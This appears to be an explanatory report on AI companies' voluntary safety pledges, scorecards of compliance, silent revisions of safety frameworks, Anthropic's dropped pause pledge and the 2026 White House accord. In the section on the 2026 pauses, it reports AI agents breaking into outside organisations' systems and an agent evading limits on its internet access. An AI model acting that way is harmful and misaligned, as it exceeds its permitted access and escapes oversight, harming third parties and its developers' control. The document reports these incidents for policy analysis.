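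The promises about particular models also had a narrow scope. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then on the market. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing one, so even a company far behind OpenAI would have commitments to meet.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 overlap with this list but add a deadline. The UK government announced that leading developers that had not yet published safety frameworks would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The law firm Freshfields explains that each framework would state the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

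The deadline for publishing frameworks comes closest to a verifiable milestone in either pledge, because anyone can check whether a developer has published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found only twelve developers with a published framework in December 2025. The Seoul commitments had 20 signatories by then, so at least eight had missed the deadline by many months. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, reports that Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, still had no published framework. It also urges Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one.

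### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 indicators and scored all 16 signatories. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

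Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two gave the same score in 363 cases, or 76 percent, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement. But they awarded a point about half the time, so they would have agreed on about half the scores by chance. On average, they disagreed on about seven of a company's 30 indicators. A gap of one or two points between companies therefore means little, but a gap of ten probably reflects a real difference.

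OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83 percent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 percent). Different versions of the abstract give the overall average as 52, 53 or 54 percent. The results section of the published conference paper gives 53.3 percent, which matches the full grid of scores used to calculate the averages below.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
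| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publishing reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Using AI for society's problems | 3 | 35% |

The two figures for model weights differ because of Palantir, which sells software but, as far as the researchers know, does not develop frontier models. The grid gives Palantir full marks by default, leaving ten companies at zero. The abstract counts Palantir as a zero, which raises the number of zeros to 11 and lowers the average to 17 percent. In either case, no other company met all three indicators.

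The high score for labelling is also partly automatic, because half of the companies did not make models that produce sound or images and so received full marks by default. The other half averaged about 84 percent, which is still the best result for any promise.

### How one indicator works

The promise to protect model weights includes "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" to identify employees who might steal or leak the weights. To earn the point, a company had to show that it had such a programme for its models or AI services.

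Anthropic was the only developer to earn credit for guarding against insider threats, because its security standard mentions an insider-risk programme. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to its customers but scored zero because it did not clearly say that it used this to protect its own AI systems. Amazon scored zero because the researchers found nothing specific to its Nova models.

OpenAI also scored zero. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 news article next to that score, titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". If the article was right, OpenAI was at least starting to build something of this kind. The scoring rules exclude news reports, but a clear statement in a security document might have earned the point.

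Some other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies received credit for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency set up. Meta received credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues deliberately credited useful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, because the White House had not said what would be enough to fulfil a pledge.

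### Early and late signatories

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for those that signed in September. The July group's extra time is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had over 15 months before the scoring ended.

The gap would be larger without the automatic points. Six of the eight September signatories automatically received full marks for labelling, compared with two of the seven July signatories, and Palantir also received its three points for model weights automatically. Leaving out those indicators for the companies they did not apply to gives averages of about 68 percent for the July signatories and 38 percent for the September signatories.

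This looks like the pattern researchers suspected in the Climate Challenge and WasteWise, where late joiners seemed to do less. But the July group also consisted mostly of the largest and most advanced developers. Six of its seven members belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and none of the later signatories did. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, the same as Adobe and Stability AI from the September group.

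The scores therefore cannot separate the effect of signing early from the effects of being a leading developer or belonging to the forum. The forum may have helped, because it publishes guidance on safety practices and membership earned companies some of their information-sharing points. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices probably fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Some later signatories promised to protect the weights of powerful models even though they mostly did not develop models.

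### Safety frameworks compared with other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, uses a much stricter standard. It scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

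These scores are compatible with the 80 percent that Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic, because the two studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues looked for a minimum acceptable step towards each promise, while SaferAI's researchers asked whether the frameworks would give the public the assurance it might expect from a nuclear operator. SaferAI's researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

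They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. Many companies could therefore improve by adopting practices already in use. The gap was widest for governance, where copying the best would earn 75 percent and the median was 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most did not mention a senior executive responsible for risk. Other industries have had both for decades, so the novelty of AI does little to justify their absence.

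The frameworks are weakest at defining how much risk a company would tolerate, which the most important Seoul promise depends on. Every company scored below 25 percent on this. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. It is hard to show that a company broke its promise to stop at an intolerable level of risk if it never defined that level. Most frameworks also let the company decide whether to pause, with phrases such as "may consider".

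Companies now have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that states an exact threshold therefore takes a risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Players in the pledge experiments had a similar incentive, since they could avoid a fine by promising little.

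### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers more broadly. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators. The evidence included safety benchmarks, reported incidents and military contracts as well as company documents. The experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

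The table also lists which pledges each company had signed and whether it had answered the institute's questionnaire. An A is worth 4.0 points and an F 0.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Answered questionnaire | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes, as Google | Yes | C (2.01) |
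| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No | Yes, as Zhipu | Yes | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | F (0.33) |

The signatories of the Seoul commitments include the three highest-scoring companies and the lowest-scoring one. Alibaba Cloud signed neither these commitments nor the 2023 pledge, but it scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which both signed in Seoul. Signing the Seoul commitments is therefore a weak predictor of a company's grade. The four signatories of the 2023 pledge took the top four places, but they are also large American companies that had worked on AI for years.

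The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer questions, or their answers may simply show the experts more good practices to credit. The index also rewards some kinds of openness directly. One indicator covers engagement with the questionnaire and another covers the Seoul commitments, so using the overall grade to test whether the Seoul pledge worked would be partly circular.

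Some grades reflect the law more than a company's own efforts. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− for their safety frameworks although neither had published one. The institute explains that these ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. Since the previous edition, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. But the institute had added indicators for military use and safety incidents, so companies may have lost marks for conduct that earlier editions did not grade in the same way. The reviewers also criticised leading companies for weakening their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

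### Should silence count as failure?

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they can miss good practices that a company keeps secret and give credit for practices that exist mainly on paper. The index reduces this problem by using incidents and benchmarks, but its questionnaire answers still come from the companies.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept its promises without publishing any evidence. Only one of the eight White House promises, the one about public reports, committed companies to disclosure. The researchers still consider it fair to judge companies by their public documents, because the commitments were public and the companies had said they supported transparency. That is a good argument for publishing more, but a score of zero for insider threats doesn't show that a company broke its promise.

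They also reply that secrecy is not always necessary. At least one company had published something relevant to each indicator on model weights, so others could probably do the same without helping thieves.

The scores for public reports are much better evidence because a failure to publish can itself break the promise. Companies averaged 64 percent on these seven indicators and 50 percent on the other 23. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only five published safety evaluations for severe risks, and all five had signed in July 2023. Five published the results of adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to see whether it is fit for release. The commitments allowed companies to withhold dangerous details, but this can hardly explain why most published no such evaluations.

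Disclosure was a larger part of the Seoul commitments. Companies promised to publish their frameworks, including thresholds, and to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments. A published framework without clear thresholds therefore falls short of the promise, even if the company has precise ones internally.

Asking companies directly is another way to find unpublished practices. According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original White House signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Wang and colleagues' results largely agree with hers, which is some evidence that their method did not miss much, although a company's answers to a journalist are no more verified than the claims on its website.

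Scorecards may lead companies to disclose more. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), Cumming reports that five leading companies took part in the index's survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition.

### Did the pledges cause any of these practices?

The scorecards record what companies were doing, or said they were doing, on a certain date. They have no comparison group, so none of them shows that a pledge changed what a company did.

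Wang and colleagues awarded some points for decisions that companies made before signing. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children partly for a task force that dates from 2019, four years before it signed. Scale AI earned one for an acceptable-use policy from 2022. The researchers' automated search also went back to the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. Counting earlier actions is reasonable in a study of whether companies were meeting the commitments, but it makes the scores a poor measure of whether the commitments changed what companies did.

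The Seoul deadline offers a better chance of finding an effect. If a company had no framework before the Seoul summit and published one shortly before the summit in France, the pledge is a likely reason. The pledge cannot explain frameworks published before it, and it is a weaker explanation for later ones because European and Californian law also began to require them. Even a framework written because of the pledge would not show that the company had made its models safer.

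To estimate the effect of the White House pledge, researchers would need to score companies that signed and companies that did not, before and after July 2023. They could use archived web pages for the earlier scores. They could also compare the promised practices with similar ones that the pledge left out, using the triple-difference method from the study of banks.

Suppose, with invented figures, that signatories' scores rose by 30 points on the promised practices and by 20 on the others. If non-signatories' scores rose by 15 and 10 points, the estimated effect of the pledge would be:

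(30 − 20) − (15 − 10) = 5 points

A scorecard that covered only the signatories' promised practices would show the full 30-point improvement, though most of that improvement would have come from industry-wide changes or from signatories improving in general.

A suitable comparison group would be hard to find. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the 2023 pledge, but they work under different laws and have different resources. Apple signed a year after the first group and could serve as a comparison for that year, but it is only one company. Non-signatories might also have copied the signatories' practices. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a well-designed study could probably detect only a large effect.

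Companies could make this research easier by publishing when and why they adopted each practice. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report what they have done about each commitment, for example after six months, partly to show whether the pledge changed anything. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. If such pages gave the date each practice began, outsiders could at least exclude those that began before the company signed.

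## How AI developers revised their commitments and acted under pressure

A scorecard grades a company's promises as they stand on one day. The company may later fall short of a promise, interpret it narrowly or rewrite it. Since 2023, critics have accused AI developers of all three. In 2026, however, two of the companies they criticised stopped some of their own work at short notice.

### Two earlier promises

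In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find ways to control future AI systems much more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

Outsiders could not check the promise, despite its seemingly precise figure, because OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it had secured and set no amount for any single year. The promise would also matter less as the company grew. If OpenAI later had ten times as much computing power, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be only 2 percent of the new total.

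OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. These accounts suggest that the company was not on course to keep its promise. But the four years had not passed and no outsider had the figures, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it. If OpenAI had set a target for the first year and published the total, it would have been clear by July 2024 whether the company was keeping its promise.

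Google and its critics disagreed about when its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was due. Under the 2023 White House commitments, companies were to publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch, in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), that the March version was "experimental" and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. The model became generally available in June, so by Google's reading the report was two months early, but critics considered it late because they counted from the March release.

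In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Google replied that it was honouring them. The critics' reading seems closer to the purpose of a safety report, since people were already using the model in March. But the companies had never defined "release", so Google could choose its own deadline.

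### How much companies change without saying so

Companies can also change the text of a promise. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of the safety frameworks from the twelve developers that have published one. Seven had issued at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven companies, and 173 of the commitments appeared only in the later version.

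Zhu counts any statement that commits the company to a practice, whether it uses "must" or only "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording at the same strength does not count.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would have learned of it. A change is "announced" if the account identifies it and its direction. It is "partially announced" if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without making clear what happened to it. Otherwise it is "silent". This gives two measures:

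strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates cover the other eight pairs. These contain 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate is therefore 252/392, or 64 percent, and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30 percent.

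The largest of these revisions is Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes in it, 28 of them announced, 31 partially announced and 27 silent. The strict rate is (27 + 31)/86, or 67 percent, and the lenient rate 27/86, or 31 percent. One change from each group shows how the coding works:

- **Announced.** Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if a model became too capable for the security it had in place. Its blog post explained at length that it was loosening promises of this kind.
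- **Partially announced.** The old version required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of further improvements. The post described a new report every three to six months but did not mention that the fourfold trigger had gone.
- **Silent.** Anthropic stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The post did not mention the list.

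Zhu counts the second change as a weakening. Another reader might disagree, because reports every three to six months could be more frequent than the old assessments.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
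| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | no account | no account | 65% |

The last column includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document. Across all twelve pairs, companies weakened, removed or moved commitments in 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75 percent. That percentage makes the pattern seem more widespread than it was, because it leaves out commitments that stayed the same. The earlier versions contained 536 commitments, so the 230 changes affected about 43 percent of them.

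Developers disclosed some weakened commitments more clearly than others. Meta had promised not to release models in its "high" risk category, but stated in its changelog that it would now deploy them with mitigations. Google DeepMind was less clear about the change to its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new text mentions only substantial acceleration "from historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI replaced its promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the decision to the company. None of the twelve items in its changelog covers this change.

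### Whether companies hide the weakenings

On the strict measure, companies were silent on 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, so companies were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening. When they did mention a change, they were vague more often about weakenings (69 of 126) than about strengthenings (12 of 38).

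Zhu calculates that a gap as large as the strict one would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022). But this test treats every change as independent, although many come from the same document, and Zhu warns that it overstates precision when he compares different kinds of account. In a cruder check that counts revisions, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight. If each revision were a coin toss, seven or more would come out this way about 3.5 percent of the time. Some of these comparisons include only two or four strengthenings, so the pattern is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

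Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling, because an organisation keeping up appearances for outsiders will describe what it adds more readily than what it loosens. He draws no conclusion about motives, since the people who write a changelog may just be proud of the new measures they worked on.

A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would make silent revision much harder. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions in Zhu's collection. Zhu traced the one from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it showed all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries did not identify two of them on the strict measure. But Anthropic's list of versions has no redline for 3.0, where readers needed one most. California now requires large developers to publish a revised framework, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to send each update to the EU's AI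 Office, but neither requires a list of every change.

Companies have also replaced files without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them harmless. The exception was Meta, which changed its framework in March 2025 but still called it version 1.1. After one of the edits, the whole framework no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones.

### How far to trust the figures

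Zhu's study is a single-author preprint. Claude models did much of the coding, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies assessed. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. He later re-examined every entry on which repeated runs of the model had disagreed with him. No one else coded the documents independently.

The published figures show no obvious favouritism towards Anthropic. Its strict rate over its two revisions is 62 percent, compared with 66 percent for the other companies. If Zhu leaves Anthropic out, 67 percent of changes to existing commitments still weaken them. These comparisons could miss a bias shared by all the Claude models, so a second human coder would be a better safeguard.

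The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less well on whether a company had announced it. On that question, the two models Zhu used as second coders had agreement scores of about 0.6 with his codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is especially fragile because it fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

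The result also depends on how finely Zhu divides each document. If a company loosens three related promises and mentions only one, he counts two silent changes, even though readers know roughly where to look. When he counted by section instead, the strict rate fell to 49 percent. Nobody has measured silent revision in other industries, so we can't tell whether AI developers are unusual.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

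Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other developer had such a framework. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training or delay release.

Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, though people usually describe it as unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version, in October 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards.

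That second version also softened the pledge itself. If a model needed the third level of safeguards (ASL-3) before they were ready, Anthropic could now use interim measures. Zhu classes this as a silent weakening. In the changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic described the revision as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could defend that description, because the interim measures had to give the same level of assurance. But a reader of the changelog would not have known that the company now had an alternative to pausing.

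Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place when they came due in May 2025. In the same month, it narrowed the security standard they had to meet, excluding theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained the change openly, arguing that such thefts had little bearing on the risks in question. The pledge therefore seems to have led to real work, but the company could still adjust the target when it came due.

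Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but moved the stronger ones it had planned for more capable models to its recommendations for the industry. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a significant lead, and the delay lasts only as long as the lead does. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it has to match them.

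### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change, including that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not confidently say they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models appeared before the trials finished.

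Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models reached these thresholds, but they mostly had not. It thought one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards by itself, citing the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

The policy's main argument is that if one developer paused while its competitors continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

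Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Fines for missing a target create the same problem, because they can lead companies to choose easy targets. Anthropic would also have decided for itself whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* links the change to a Pentagon pressure campaign. Anthropic's announcement mentions an anti-regulatory political climate but not the Pentagon, and the timing alone does not show that the pressure led to the change.

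### The critics' answer

Many critics agree that a pause by one company might achieve little, but they object that Anthropic gained from a promise and then withdrew it before keeping it became difficult. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still wants the company to answer for breaking its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes a similar case and credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule.

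Accounts differ on how firmly Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy. He accepts that people easily got the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind them. In 2023 one of them, Evan Hubinger, rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger replies in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had said only what the conditions were, not that they would never change.

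Both sides can quote the documents accurately. But a company's right to revise a policy does not show how readily it will do so, and Anthropic's staff apparently encouraged people to think the company would not use that right to drop the pause. One commenter says that people made career decisions relying on the pledge. Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specific examples.

In the join-or-deliver model, Anthropic gained the reputation (R) in 2023, when the cost of delivering (c) was still low because no model was near the higher thresholds. By 2026 the cost had risen, and Anthropic changed its pledge. An outside auditor could have confirmed every year that the company had not broken the pledge, but would have learned little about what it would do when a pause became expensive.

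Anthropic says in its defence that the policy pushed it to build better safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. If so, the pledge worked partly as supporters of aspirational talk would expect. However, the evidence for the effect inside Anthropic comes from the company itself. The effect on competitors is easier to see from outside, but they may also have been responding to governments.

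Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to lower their own standards without becoming more open in return. Less than two months later, Meta replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations". That fits their concern, but OpenAI had already allowed itself in 2025 to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

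### New targets that the company grades itself

Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The company will grade its own progress towards these interim targets.

Some of Anthropic's goals are easier to check than others. One is to publish a set of policy proposals, and anyone can see whether it has done so. Another is to become better at finding flaws in its own systems than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting flaws. An outsider would need both sets of results to check that, and Anthropic holds them.

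Anthropic has promised to keep old roadmaps online and to try not to lower goals merely because it cannot reach them. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports only in certain cases, such as when a report on an exceptionally capable model has significant redactions. A third party will check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good, much like the Canadian audits of Responsible Care.

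Engadget reports that Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, liked the emphasis on transparent reporting. But he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the company accepts a little more risk each time because there is no fixed limit.

### The pauses of 2026

In his April 2026 post, thezvi put more hope in stands a company takes in the moment than in promises about the future. Within six months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted some of their work.

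| When | What the company did | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August | In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| August | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
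| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got around limits on its internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it |

A company may have taken each of these actions because of a prior commitment, an incident or fear of regulation. If it was keeping a commitment, it should have acted when a condition in its framework was met, whether or not anything had gone wrong in public. If it was responding to an incident, it should have acted soon afterwards, and the action should have affected the kind of work involved in the incident. If it feared regulation, it should have acted around the time of investigations or bills and preferred steps that politicians could see.

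**OpenAI in August.** The incident is the best explanation for the pause in training. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI described the pause and the delayed run in *Path to Astra* (2026).

But a commitment probably played a part too. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level even during development, so the pause looks much more like a company following its own rules.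 The disruption was limited, however, as OpenAI started its largest run on 28 August and began to release Astra six days later.

The incident Anthropic disclosed on 30 July explains the halt it described in August better than its commitment does. Its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, describes the halt, which stopped work closely related to what had gone wrong. Under the new RSP, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both of which concern competitors, not accidents in its own tests.

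Anthropic paused some of its work six months after dropping its general pledge to pause, so a company evidently doesn't need such a pledge to stop for a few weeks after an accident. The old pledge was for a harder case, in which a model is too dangerous, nothing has gone wrong yet, and the safeguards might take years.

Reports agree that an incident preceded OpenAI's September pause in model training but differ about which one. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the trigger to 20 September, when an agent evaded a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connects the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

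If the second account is right, fear of the government is harder to rule out as a motive. The Senate had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack earlier that month, and Axios reports that the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating AI developers for weeks. But OpenAI had called for compulsory national rules on 9 September, and President Trump had rejected new guardrails by 14 September. A company trying to prevent a federal law would have had little reason to make such a large concession then. It might still have wanted to show investigators that it was in control.

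OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for an action that followed from a commitment. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to test results, not to a new accident. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and after that summer OpenAI had reason to fear another public failure, so it might have held the model back even without a safety framework. The news came one day before OpenAI signed the White House accord, but the timing is weak evidence that the accord was the reason.

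The explanations also overlap because California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, so a developer that keeps a commitment may be doing so partly to avoid a fine.

Outsiders also know about most of these acts only because the companies announced them. They can see whether a model goes on sale, but not whether a training run has stopped or how much of a company's computing power is idle. An auditor with access to the computing records could verify that a pause happened and compare its dates with the test results. The clearest evidence that a commitment had worked would be a long pause that began when a model crossed a published threshold, without an accident or investigation that could explain it instead.

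## The 2026 White House accord and its dated targets

Six companies have promised to hire an auditor, who with the right access could settle many of the doubts about how AI developers behave under pressure. The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and on 3 December they agreed dates for its main steps. The first dates fall at the end of December.

### What the companies signed

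The accord's text fits on one page. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls, which Infosecurity Magazine describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
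2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the faults.

These layers address the weak governance that SaferAI's researchers found in most developers' safety frameworks. But the accord contains no penalty, names no enforcer and does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

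Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. In October the task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what it could do to a company that ignored the accord.

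### The dates of 3 December

Press accounts disagree about how firm the dates are. LaCasse calls them binding deadlines in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". CNA quotes the White House statement, which uses different language for different targets.

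The companies each promised to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, both to keep watch on "model safety", and to announce a process for putting internal controls into practice by the same day. They "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. The wording for the board review is softer. Each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by that date and review its compliance with the accord, so a company whose committee first met in March could say that it had kept its word.

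The January promise in the White House statement also mentions only minimum standards for controls, although LaCasse describes the controls themselves as due by then. A company could write its standards in January and build the controls a year later.

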